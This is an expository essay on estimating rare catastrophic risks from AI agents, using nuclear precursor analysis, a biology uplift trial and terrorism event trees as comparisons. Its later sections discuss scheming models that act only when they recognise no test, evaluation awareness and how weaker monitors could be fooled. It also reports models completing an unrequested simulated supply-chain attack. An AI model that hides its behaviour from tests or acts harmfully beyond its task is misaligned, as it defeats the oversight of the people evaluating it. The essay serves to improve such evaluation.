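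But their main test case was much simpler than that example. The model had to write one line of code that compares two secret values safely, and it failed if it wrote an ordinary comparison whose timing could leak information. On longer pieces of code, failures took several forms, and the amplified model didn't always reproduce them. This is a version of the surrogate problem, because the failures an evaluator makes common may not be the ones that occur in the deployed model. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

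*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation to estimate how often a model's reply becomes extremely long or repetitive. Length divides easily into steps, since every reply that reaches 10,000 tokens has already passed 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's internals. But the researchers generated the queries artificially from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. They therefore present their probabilities as a common reference for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see such replies.

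Developers may also be tempted to train a model to improve its score, which brings back the danger that CAST exposed. Schwarzer and Niekum trained small models to make forecasts of their worst behaviour more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, their method cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and made leaks much rarer. But in a version without the rule that protects against raising the risk, and with a fixed split between test and deployment prompts, training improved the forecast by making the model worse. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

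Their score covered only the first token of each reply, so a model could also have lowered it by revealing the password later. To check, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. In this case, training had removed the harm as well as the signal, but showing this required a measurement that had not been used in training.

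Most of these experiments involve single replies, whereas an agent reaches a catastrophe through a series of actions. An evaluator could still apply the idea at a late step. Once the server-maintenance agent has obtained access it shouldn't have, the evaluator could calculate the probability that its next command is destructive, without letting it run any command. This would give a number even if the agent never chose such a command in the tests. Like the word-for-word proxy, it would miss destructive commands that the evaluator hadn't thought of, and it wouldn't show whether the company could repair the damage.

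## Precursor counts in reactor safety, a laboratory trial and AI tests

Nuclear regulators were counting precursors long before anyone tested AI agents. The review committee that criticised the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 also asked for more use of operating experience, and the NRC responded in 1979 by starting the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts estimate how close each actual malfunction came to damaging a reactor core.

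### Placing a malfunction on an event tree

The law requires US nuclear plants to report failures of their safety functions. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 such reports from 1969 to 1979. They reviewed 529 in detail, identified 169 as precursors and classed 52 of those as significant, meaning each had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to severe core damage.

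The calculation depends on whether the malfunction started an accident sequence. If a plant lost its outside power supply, for example, that step has already happened. The analyst starts from that point on the event tree and calculates the probability that enough of the remaining safety systems would fail for the core to be damaged.

If a test finds a safety system broken while the plant is running normally, analysts also have to estimate the chance that the plant would have needed it. Plants lost outside power about 0.041 times a year. When a monthly test found a broken system, the analysts assumed it had been broken for half a month, so the chance of losing power in that time was about 0.041/24, or 1 in 600. They multiplied this by the probability that the other systems would fail too.

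The fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 is an example of a malfunction that started a sequence. It damaged control cables, and the operators lost the main pumps that could force water into the reactor at high pressure. They opened relief valves to lower the pressure so that weaker pumps could supply water. Those valves later failed and stayed closed for nearly four hours, but the core was never severely damaged.

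*Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) compares two analyses of this fire, one from the 1982 report and the other from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body.

| Probability that | 1982 report | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| The high-pressure water supply is lost | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| The operators can't lower the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| The low-pressure water supply fails | 0.1 | 0.01 |
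| The core suffers severe damage | 0.39 | below 0.0036 |

The core is in danger if the high-pressure supply is lost and either the pressure stays high or the low-pressure supply fails. With the 1982 report's probabilities, these branches give 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 0.33, and the rest of the tree brings the total to 0.39. With INPO's probabilities, they give 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035.

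The two trees were similar, so the hundredfold difference came from the probabilities on the branches. Much of the difference concerned how far operators could have improvised. For example, they could have restored one high-pressure system by fitting a short piece of pipe that the plant kept nearby. The 1982 report did not count this possibility, and INPO thought operators deserved more credit for coping with failures. The fire ended without core damage, but a single such outcome is consistent with both figures, so it can't show which is right.

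### From near misses to an accident rate

Minarick and Kukielka then estimated how often severe core damage should occur. They added the conditional probabilities of the events that had started an accident sequence, divided the sum by the 432 reactor-years of US operation, and roughly corrected for counting the same risk more than once. The result was 1.7 to 4.5 cases per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years.

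Three events account for about 85% of the upper figure. The accident at Three Mile Island damaged a core, so it counted as 1. Browns Ferry counted as 0.39, and a 1978 instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California as 0.25. These add up to 1.64, which over 432 reactor-years is 3.8 per 1,000 reactor-years.

The estimate was controversial because it was much higher than those from conventional risk assessments. *Interim Research Information Letter 136, Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983) puts the average of the assessments published by then at about 0.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. Minogue directed the NRC's research office, which sponsored the precursor work. INPO claimed the new figure was 30 times too high. It argued that the analysis left useful equipment out of the event trees, used failure probabilities that were too pessimistic and gave the operators too little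 credit.

Minogue replied that INPO's factor of 30 apparently came from leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the summed probabilities of all the other significant precursors. Those sums included malfunctions that had not started an accident sequence, which don't belong in the rate. When the NRC calculated the rate the same way from both sets of probabilities, the difference was much smaller.

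| Severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years | 1982 report | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| All events that started an accident sequence | 4.5 | 0.76 |
| The same, without the three largest events | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary event trees, for one type of reactor | 0.67 | 0.15 |

INPO had also averaged the Three Mile Island accident over about 1,500 reactor-years, including years from reactors abroad, without looking for other precursors in the added years. This would lower the estimated rate even if the added years had been just as dangerous.

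The accident record was too short to decide who was right. One accident in 432 reactor-years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true accident rate from about 1 in 17,000 reactor-years to 1 in 78. If the conventional figure of 0.3 per 1,000 reactor-years were correct, the chance of at least one accident in that time would still have been 12%.

Basin and colleagues, who worked for the same company as the people who wrote the 1982 report, recommended treating the rate as a rough indicator of past performance. They thought the method was reasonable for ranking events but advised against using the rate as an absolute estimate or a forecast.

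### Counting one accident several times

INPO also objected to adding failures that had happened to the probabilities of failures that had not. Adding them can inflate the total even if every probability is right. Suppose an evaluator scores 100,000 runs of the server-maintenance agent in the same way, by assigning each run the probability of catastrophe from the furthest step it reached.

| Furthest step reached | Runs | Probability of catastrophe from there | Sum of scores |
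|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts outside its instructions | 950 | 1/1,000 | 0.95 |
| 2. Looks for extra access | 45 | 1/50 | 0.90 |
| 3. Obtains that access | 4 | 1/5 | 0.80 |
| 4. Does irreversible harm | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 3.65 |

The expected number of catastrophes is 1, but the scores add up to 3.65. The score of 1/1,000 for a run at step 1 already includes the chance that such a run continues to the end. The evaluator gives that score to the runs that stopped and also scores the runs that continued, which counts some of the risk more than once.

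The same thing happens with reactors. A loss of cooling water gets a small score if the backups worked, because they might have failed, and a large score if they did fail. According to Minogue, the 1982 report acknowledged that its rate might be up to three times too high for this reason. The NRC office that regulates reactors suspected the error was considerably larger.

That office proposed dividing each precursor into the part that analysts had observed and the failures that could have followed. To avoid bias, the analysts have to decide where to divide them before looking at the events. For the server agent, the evaluator would choose one step in advance, count every run that reached it and multiply by the probability of catastrophe from there. Step 1 gives 1,000 × 1/1,000 and step 2 gives 50 × 1/50, so either step gives an estimate of one catastrophe. An evaluator who adds the two results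 counts the same catastrophe twice.

### What the reactor counts revealed

Minogue considered the accident rate the programme's least reliable result, because estimates further along an event tree depend more on extrapolation and less on observation. He thought the programme was most reliable when used to pick out the few dozen most serious events from thousands of reports.

Counting real failures also captured those with a common cause. The auxiliary feedwater system is a backup that supplies water to remove heat from some reactors. Its eight reported failures, reduced to 6.1 after credit for quick repairs, gave a rate of 1.1 failures per 1,000 demands, 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. In several of the eight cases, a single problem, such as clogged strainers or overtightened packings, had disabled more than one pump. A count of whole-system failures already includes the effect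 of such dependence between parts, so an analyst doesn't need to know how strong it is. Minogue believed that these correlated failures, along with subtle interactions that risk assessments couldn't model, explained the significant differences between the two approaches.

The scores were worse at showing which events were most dangerous. The list of 52 includes relief valves that stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977 and at Three Mile Island in March 1978. Both events scored about 1 in 1,000, near the bottom of the list. A year later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island after a loss of feedwater, and the core was severely damaged. Minogue notes that risk assessments could predict the equipment failures in that accident but did not model the operators' mistaken actions well. The low scores probably gave too little weight to the chance that operators would make matters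 worse, though they could have been correct, since unlikely events do happen.

Individual scores could also be badly wrong because the event trees were generic. The owner of the La Crosse plant in Wisconsin complained that the analysts had misunderstood the plant's cooling systems. The analysts agreed and reduced the probability for one event from 1.8 in 100 to about 1.2 in 10,000.

### Later corrections

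After reviewing the criticism, the analysts lowered the estimate for 1969 to 1979 slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The follow-up study, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, covered 1980 and 1981 and adopted improvements suggested in comments on the first report. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison 2004) gives the follow-up study's estimate as 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years.

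Most of the fall in the rate came from the absence of another event like Three Mile Island or Browns Ferry. Without the three largest events, the earlier rate was only about 0.8, so the rest of the record improved about fivefold. Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, added protection and less coupling between failures. The plants had changed a great deal after the Three Mile Island accident, and Novak, in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, expected required modifications to deal with about 85% of the risk in the 1982 report. An analyst can reasonably give credit for such repairs, but one who removes every past surprise from the record also needs to allow for surprises that have not happened yet.

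The programme's reports on 1984 to 1986 listed the number of precursors at each level of probability instead of giving an average accident rate. Starting with the 1992 events, plant operators reviewed the analyses before publication, and starting with the 1994 events, the analysts used models of individual plants. Sattison warns that changes in the selection rules and models make the reports unsuitable for judging the overall trend in risk.

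The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the threshold at 1 in 1 million for a precursor and 1 in 1,000 for a significant precursor. If a reactor shuts down unexpectedly while one of its safety systems is also degraded, analysts calculate the risk from each and use the higher figure. The NRC now tracks how often precursors occur, which makes its trends less dependent on the exact probability assigned to any one event, though which events pass the threshold still depends on the models.

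### A biology trial in which few people finished

In reactor safety, the final step was too rare to count. A recent biology trial had a similar problem because its final step occurred in about 6% of cases. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do practical laboratory work with or without help from language models, to test whether the models' strong scores on biology benchmarks carry over to physical work. Benchmarks don't test hands-on skill or whether a beginner can get useful advice from a model and apply it over a long task.

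The main measure was whether a participant completed the whole sequence of tasks. Four of 77 people (5.2%) did so with the models, and five of 76 (6.6%) did so without them. By a standard approximation, these results are consistent with the models cutting the completion rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it.

The trial therefore had little power to detect even a large benefit. If help from the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 320 people in each group. The similar completion rates are not evidence that the models made no difference.

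More people complete a single task than complete them all, so there are more successes to count on individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but doesn't rule out a small harm.

Pooling assumes that the models' effect is similar enough across tasks that results from one task help estimate the effect on others. If the models help greatly with planning but not with manual skill, the average could be inaccurate for both. The analysis also has to account for each person attempting several tasks. Someone who is careful at one task is probably careful at others, so five attempts by one person provide less information than one attempt each by five people.

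Applying the pooled estimate to the whole sequence requires the further assumption that help raises the conditional success rate of each step by the same factor. If the sequence had three steps, a factor of 1.4 would make completion 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as likely, and the ends of the interval would make it 0.4 and 18 times as likely. Even a fairly good estimate for one step can therefore leave the effect on the whole sequence very uncertain.

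The benefit may also not multiply at all, because help changes who reaches the later steps. In this made-up example, 100 people attempt a two-step sequence with and without help.

| Out of 100 people | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people who pass step 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Unskilled people who pass step 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Skilled people who pass step 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Unskilled people who pass step 2 | 0 | 0 |

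Help makes people one and a half times as likely to succeed at step 1 but doesn't change how many finish. The conditional success rate at step 2 falls from 15% to 10%, because the extra people who reach it can't do it. Early success can therefore be a poor surrogate for completion. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the step 2 success rates of people who passed step 1 with and without help, though the two groups would no longer be random samples of the same population.

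The trial's main strength is that participants were randomly assigned, so a large enough difference between the groups could be attributed to the models. Its estimates apply to beginners using models from mid-2025, and newer models may help more.

### An attack that an AI system often completed

Sometimes a late step is common enough to count directly. In September 2026, AISI reported on a simulated test in which AI systems could carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

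Measuring rates this high takes few runs. About 27 runs are enough to measure a rate of 29.2% to within about 30% either way, and about 40 runs of each model give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Astra and Sol.

The figures combine willingness and ability, since a model had to choose the attack and carry it out. Sol's 6.3% could mean that it tried in 7% of runs and succeeded in 90% of those attempts, or that it tried in 63% and succeeded in 10%. If a later model tried just as often but succeeded in 90% of its attempts, its rate would stay at 6.3% in the first case and rise to 57% in the second. An evaluator would therefore want to report attempts and successes separately.

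The test conditions limit what the rates can predict. The version of Astra tested was a pre-release one with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off, and everything it attacked was simulated. The 29.2% is good evidence of how that version behaves when it has a similar opportunity, similar tools and no filters, but it is not the probability that an ordinary use of Astra ends in an attack.

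To estimate that probability, an evaluator would also need to know how often real work presents such an opportunity, and how often filters and human defenders would fail to stop the attack. If one use in 1,000 presented the opportunity and those defences failed one time in 20, the probability would be

0.292 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 ≈ 1.5 in 100,000.

Those two extra factors are invented, and both have to be conditional probabilities. For instance, a filter's average failure rate might be the wrong number to use if developers had measured it on harmful requests from users, because an attack that no user requested could give the filter quite different input.

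The comparison between Astra and Sol may carry over to other settings better than either model's rate does. But filters might stop one model's attacks more often than the other's, or the models might respond differently to tasks that offer less temptation.

### Comparing the three records

| Record | What analysts counted | What they still had to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor programme | Malfunctions at working plants | Whether the remaining systems and operators would have failed |
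| Biology trial | Beginners who completed tasks or the whole sequence | Whether help with single tasks makes completion more likely |
| AISI's test | Unrequested attacks completed in simulation | How often real use presents the opportunity, and whether defences would fail |

The reactor analysts had the most realistic data, because every malfunction happened at a real plant and had to be reported. But they also relied the most on judgement to estimate what could have followed each malfunction, and two groups of experts could reach estimates a hundredfold apart for the same fire. AISI's test leaves little to judgement between the counted event and a completed attack, but the attack took place in a situation built for the test.

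Each of the three records would need a different kind of further evidence. Reactor analysts can improve their estimates of the later factors by studying how operators perform in emergencies. A new biology trial could recruit more people or start some of them partway through the sequence, though prepared starting points would raise the usual doubts. AISI could repeat its test with the filters switched on and with tasks closer to ordinary work. A much lower attack rate with the filters on would show that they stop this kind of attack. If the rate fell sharply on the more ordinary tasks, that would mean the original rate depended heavily on how the test was set up.

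## When the agent chooses whether and when to act

Reactor analysts can assume that a pump fails about as often on an ordinary day as on inspection day. But an AI agent's harmful actions may be choices, which can depend on who is watching, how much is at stake and how likely the action is to work. Such choices may not have a rate at all.

Deliberate acts can have measurable rates. Insurers calculate burglary rates although every burglary is deliberate, and AISI measured how often GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for. Such rates are useful as long as the conditions behind the choices stay much the same. If every house on a street gets an alarm, last year's burglary rate for that street no longer applies, and the rate on the next street may rise. Specialists in terrorism risk have argued in detail about how this affects a product of probabilities.

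### An event tree for terrorists

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk from 28 biological threats, such as anthrax, using event trees, a method borrowed from reactor safety. Two years later, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults in it.

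The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the committee's report, describes the tree's 17 stages. At 12 of them the attackers made a choice, such as which target to attack, and at the other five the authorities had a chance to detect or stop the attackers. Experts supplied probabilities for the outcomes at every stage, including the attackers' choices. The software multiplied the probabilities along each path, typically getting about 1 in 10 billion, and then multiplied the result by the expected number of deaths.

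The committee found various mathematical errors, but its main objection would apply even if the mathematics were correct. It thought the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Each probability in the tree depended only on what had happened at earlier stages, whereas a terrorist also considers what is likely to happen later. If scientists discovered that one of the 28 threats was far deadlier than they had believed, the tree would show more deaths from each attack that used it, but the probability of terrorists choosing it would stay the same.

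Fixed probabilities can also make a defence look much better than it is. Suppose experts think that terrorists will choose attack X with a probability of 10% and attack Y with a probability of 90%, and that either would kill 1,000 people. A new vaccine cuts the deaths from Y to 100. With the old probabilities, expected deaths fall from 1,000 to

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 190.

If the terrorists learn about the vaccine and switch to X, expected deaths are still 1,000. The chain rule holds in both cases. But an engineer can improve a safety system that acts late in a reactor accident without changing how often pipes break, while a better defense against a late step in an attack can change what the attacker chooses to do at the start.

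The same point undermines calculations about repeated attacks. The tree included a stage for further attacks after a successful one, all with the same chance of getting through. The committee expected every probability in the tree to change after the first attack, as US defences did after September 2001, so it recommended removing that stage.

### Replacing the choice with the worst case

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several alternatives. The simplest turns the event tree into a decision tree. Wherever the attacker has a choice, the analyst drops the probabilities and assumes that the attacker takes the branch with the highest expected damage. Chance events, such as whether the police discover the plot, keep their probabilities. In a more elaborate version, the defender invests, the attacker sees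 the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win.

In the example of X and Y, the decision tree gives 1,000 deaths both before and after the vaccine, so the defender can see that protecting against only one of the attacks achieves nothing against an attacker who can switch. This approach produces a cautious estimate of the risk, and the committee pointed out that it doesn't require anyone to predict what terrorists will do.

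DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the report that its experts had discussed terrorists' aims and ways of deciding before giving their probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. It said a member of the committee had argued at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. DHS also thought the committee assumed an unrealistically well-informed attacker. It argued that even the US government, after years of work on computer models, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and terrorists would have no such models. They would choose according to the damage they expected, which might be quite different from the actual damage.

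The committee offered the worst case as an upper limit, though this would be a good objection to reading it as a forecast. An attacker who misjudges the options, or who wants something other than the most deaths, can't do more expected damage than one who always picks the most damaging option. The limit fails if the analyst has left an option out of the tree, but that option would be missing from DHS's version too.

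### Whether choices differ from pipe breaks

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the older approach in a 2010 article, calculating risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times its consequences. Their main premise was that every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows. They argued that an analyst can express uncertainty about what a terrorist will do as a probability, just as an engineer does for a pipe, and saw "no fundamental difference" between the two.

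Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already criticised this kind of formula for ignoring correlations between its factors. Brown, who had served on the National Research Council's committee, and Cox then answered Ezell and colleagues directly in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They start with an attacker who reads the defender's analysis. Suppose the defender ranks five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker always picks the middle one, because the defender will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two probably won't work. Whatever ranking the defender publishes, the top-ranked attack will never happen. If the attacker instead trusts the defender's judgement and picks the attack rated most likely to succeed, any ranking will prove correct, even a random one.

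These examples require the attacker to see the ranking. A defender can keep the ranking secret, but the resulting defences are much harder to hide.

In another of their examples, which doesn't depend on a leak, an attacker waits and strikes only on a day when the chance of success is high enough. For illustration, suppose that this chance varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%.

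| Attacks only if the chance of success is at least | Average wait | Average success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 day | 50% |
| 50% | 2 days | 75% |
| 90% | 10 days | 95% |
| 99% | 100 days | 99.5% |

All four attackers have the same ability. A tester who launched practice attacks on random days would measure a success rate of 50%, which is correct only for the attacker who never waits. The formula uses the probability of success given that an attack occurs, which depends on how the attacker decides when to attack.

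### Attackers who know more than the analyst

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who investigates before choosing. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, which would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split it, which would cut them to 200,000 for either plan. An analyst who looked only at which plan is more likely to work would predict B and defend against it, without allowing for the switch to A.

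| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker can't investigate | Expected deaths if the attacker can investigate B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence changes because the attacker will learn something the defender won't. When the defender doesn't know whether the attacker can investigate, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means splitting the budget.

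They add that better information can reduce the threat, because an attacker who can investigate both plans will not attack if neither would work. This lowers the number of attacks, but the information still helps the attacker. The chance of a successful attack is 60% if the attacker can't investigate either plan, and 72% if the attacker can investigate B alone or both plans.

Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. In another invented example, the defender has data on about 2,000 attacks of two types but doesn't know which attacks came from elite attackers.

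| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For both groups, type B is nearly twice as likely to succeed as type A. The defender sees only the bottom row and concludes that type A is four times as likely to succeed, but it appears so only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. If the defender strengthens the defences against type A and the attackers move to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

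Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They also cited a US government project to forecast political crises. Its evaluation found that a simple model relying heavily on the recent past could come close to the project's target of 80% accuracy. A model that only repeats the past will miss the start and end of every conflict, which are the events a forecaster most needs to predict.

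Ezell and colleagues are right that a person can have a coherent degree of belief about someone else's choice. In Brown and Cox's own example, a defender who knows that the attacker can investigate B can calculate a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker will learn, but they object that a single expert probability leaves this out. Brown and Cox and the committee are also right that a probability estimated under one set of conditions can't be carried over to another if the change affects the adversary's choice. That change was a new defence in the bioterrorism case, and for an AI agent it may be the move from a test to real use.

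### A clean record from a scheming model

A scheming model pursues a hidden goal and behaves well when it expects to be tested. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, calls this deceptive alignment in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that avoids catastrophic suggestions during training but looks for chances to make them when the harm would be real. The paper discusses this as a possibility for advanced systems and doesn't claim that today's models behave this way.

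Even if an agent has no hidden goal, 1,000 runs without a catastrophic action are compatible with a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would mean about 100 such actions over a million uses. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (March 2026) reported that frontier models can take an action at a low target rate when asked to. This is evidence that they have the ability, but not that they are inclined to use it.

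An evaluator can't tell from the test record alone whether a model fails by chance or chooses when to act. Suppose one model fails by chance in 1 of every 10,000 runs, both in tests and in use, and another acts at the same rate but only when it sees no sign of a test. After 1,000 test runs, both will probably have clean records. After 100,000, the first will have failed about ten times, while the second will still have a clean record if it recognises every test. By the rule of three, that record would support an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the second model's failure rate, but the limit applies only to its behaviour in tests, and an evaluator can't assume that it also holds in use.

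The stakes can matter even if the model never recognises a test. Suppose a model acts harmfully only when it is very likely to succeed, and such an opportunity comes up once in 10,000 uses. A test set of 1,000 ordinary tasks has about a 10% chance of including one. The evaluator would probably see no harmful action, and might also measure the later steps on ordinary opportunities, where they usually fail. The estimated probabilities that the model acts and that the later steps succeed would then both be too low, for the same reason that practice attacks on random days underestimate an attacker who waits for a good opportunity.

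### Why measuring more steps does not help

Dividing the chain into steps and measuring each one does not necessarily get around this. In the server-maintenance example, the total risk is 10 in a million, and the three factors after step 1 multiply to 1/1,000. Suppose this total is the risk in real use, but the model never takes step 1 in a test. Even if the evaluator knows the three later factors exactly, the estimate depends entirely on the upper limit for step 1.

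| Clean test runs of step 1 | Upper limit for step 1 | Upper limit for the whole chain | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.3 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.03 in a million | 10 in a million |

The upper limit is too low from the start, and every additional test makes it worse. Better measurements of the later steps wouldn't help, because all of the error is in the first factor.

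In practice, the evaluator would also have to measure the later steps from prepared states, and a model that withholds step 1 has the same reason to withhold the others. If the model takes none of the four steps in 1,000 runs of each, the product of the four upper limits is about 1 in 12 billion. Dividing the chain into eight steps would make the product even smaller. Multiplication is already unreliable when a shared goal makes the steps occur together, and here that goal also leads the model to withhold all of them in the runs that the evaluator can see.

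In the milestone method, this is a failure of the transport assumption, which must hold even after the model has concluded that nobody is testing it.

### Evaluation awareness

A clean record is more misleading the better a model is at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model never acts when it recognises a test and otherwise acts at some fixed rate, only the tests it fails to recognise provide evidence about that rate. The table assumes 1,000 clean runs.

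| Share of tests the model recognises | Runs that provide evidence | 95% upper limit on the rate when the model sees no test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

A model may also mistake real uses for tests and hold back in those too, which lowers the actual risk. If it recognises a share *d* of tests and mistakes a share *f* of real uses for tests, then

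rate in tests ÷ rate in use = (1 − d)/(1 − f).

A single figure for how accurately a model tells tests from real use is therefore not enough. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on an equal mix of both. The first recognises 99% of tests but mistakes 19% of real uses for tests, so it acts at 81 times the rate in real use that it does in tests. The second recognises 81% of tests and mistakes 1% of real uses for tests, so its rate is about five times as high in real use as in tests.

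Evaluators can ask a model whether it thinks it is in a test, or search its written reasoning for signs that it does. A scheming model may have reason to hide its suspicion, so these methods may miss some cases. They can also exaggerate the problem, because a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they knew that a program was scoring their work.

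Measuring behaviour directly is more informative. An evaluator could give the model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of testing and compare how often it takes an early step. If the model takes the step more often without the signs, the rate measured in ordinary tests is too low. If the rates are the same, testing may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

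### Tests that the model cannot tell from use

The most direct remedy is to make tests indistinguishable from real use, for example by building them from records of real tasks. If the model can't distinguish the two, and the tests cover the same situations in the same proportions as real use, it can't behave differently when tested. The usual statistics then apply to actions the model chooses as well as to chance failures.

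Even if tests were perfectly realistic, a clean record would still have its usual limits. The Alignment Research Center notes that a model usually spends much more time in use than in training. A model that can't tell the two apart could therefore act with a constant probability that is low enough to escape notice in training but high enough for it to act eventually in use.

High-stakes tests are also the hardest to make realistic, and they are where realism matters most. An evaluator can copy an ordinary maintenance task closely, but can't let an agent wreck a real power grid, and imitating one convincingly takes a lot of work. A model that waits for high stakes before acting has the most reason to look for flaws in these tests.

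### Estimating the risk from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center proposes to avoid the need to catch the model in the act. Its researchers define a distribution D of inputs, a model M, and a catastrophe detector C that examines the model's proposed action and outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They want to know

P(C(M(x)) = 1) for an input x drawn from D.

Sampling estimates this probability by running the model on many inputs and counting how often the detector outputs 1. The proposal is to calculate it from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. In the simplest version, the researchers treat the model and the detector as one series of layers. They describe the activations at the first layer by their averages and by how they vary together, then approximate how each layer changes that description. From the final description,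 they estimate the probability that the detector outputs 1, without needing to find a catastrophic input.

In one of the organisation's examples, the detector reports a catastrophe only if an action scores too high in 20 respects at once, and each high score comes from a feature inside the model that is active 1% of the time. The estimate is then (1/100)²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

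That calculation multiplies marginal rates, which treats the features as independent. If a single goal switched on all 20 features together, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100. The researchers recognize the general problem and give a simple example. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no answer in one layer, computes the same answer again in the next, and checks whether the two agree. They always do, but an estimate that handles one layer at a time treats the two answers as unrelated and gives a 50% chance of agreement. The researchers conclude that a workable method will have to consider all the layers together.

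The case for trying the method on a scheming model is that the model, however good at recognising tests, will probably misjudge one occasionally, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. A harmless model has almost no chance of carrying out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. So if the method could detect even a tiny probability of deliberate harm on test inputs, a rough estimate would be enough to tell the two models apart.

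This is still a research proposal. The organisation reported that its method had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. It also doesn't know how to build the catastrophe detector. Its default idea is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger one's actions, but the stronger system might find a catastrophic action that the weaker one could not recognise. If the stronger system could identify such actions, it could take only those and never trigger the detector.

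The estimate also covers only the inputs in D. If a model would act only when a particular opportunity arises, and the testers don't know about that opportunity or can't imitate it, even a perfect calculation for D could miss the danger. The researchers hope to solve this by including in the estimate any information the model has about the inputs it will receive. This is close to Brown and Cox's demand that a defender account for what the attacker knows, and it is just as hard to satisfy.

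### Limits that do not depend on willingness

The committee's approach to terrorists suggests a different way to set an upper limit on the risk from an AI agent. The evaluator assumes the agent will take every step it is able to take, and multiplies only the probabilities that depend on ability. In the server example, the first two steps depend on willingness, so their probabilities become 1. If an agent trying its best succeeds at the other two steps with probabilities 1/10 and 1/5, the upper limit is 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 50 per run.

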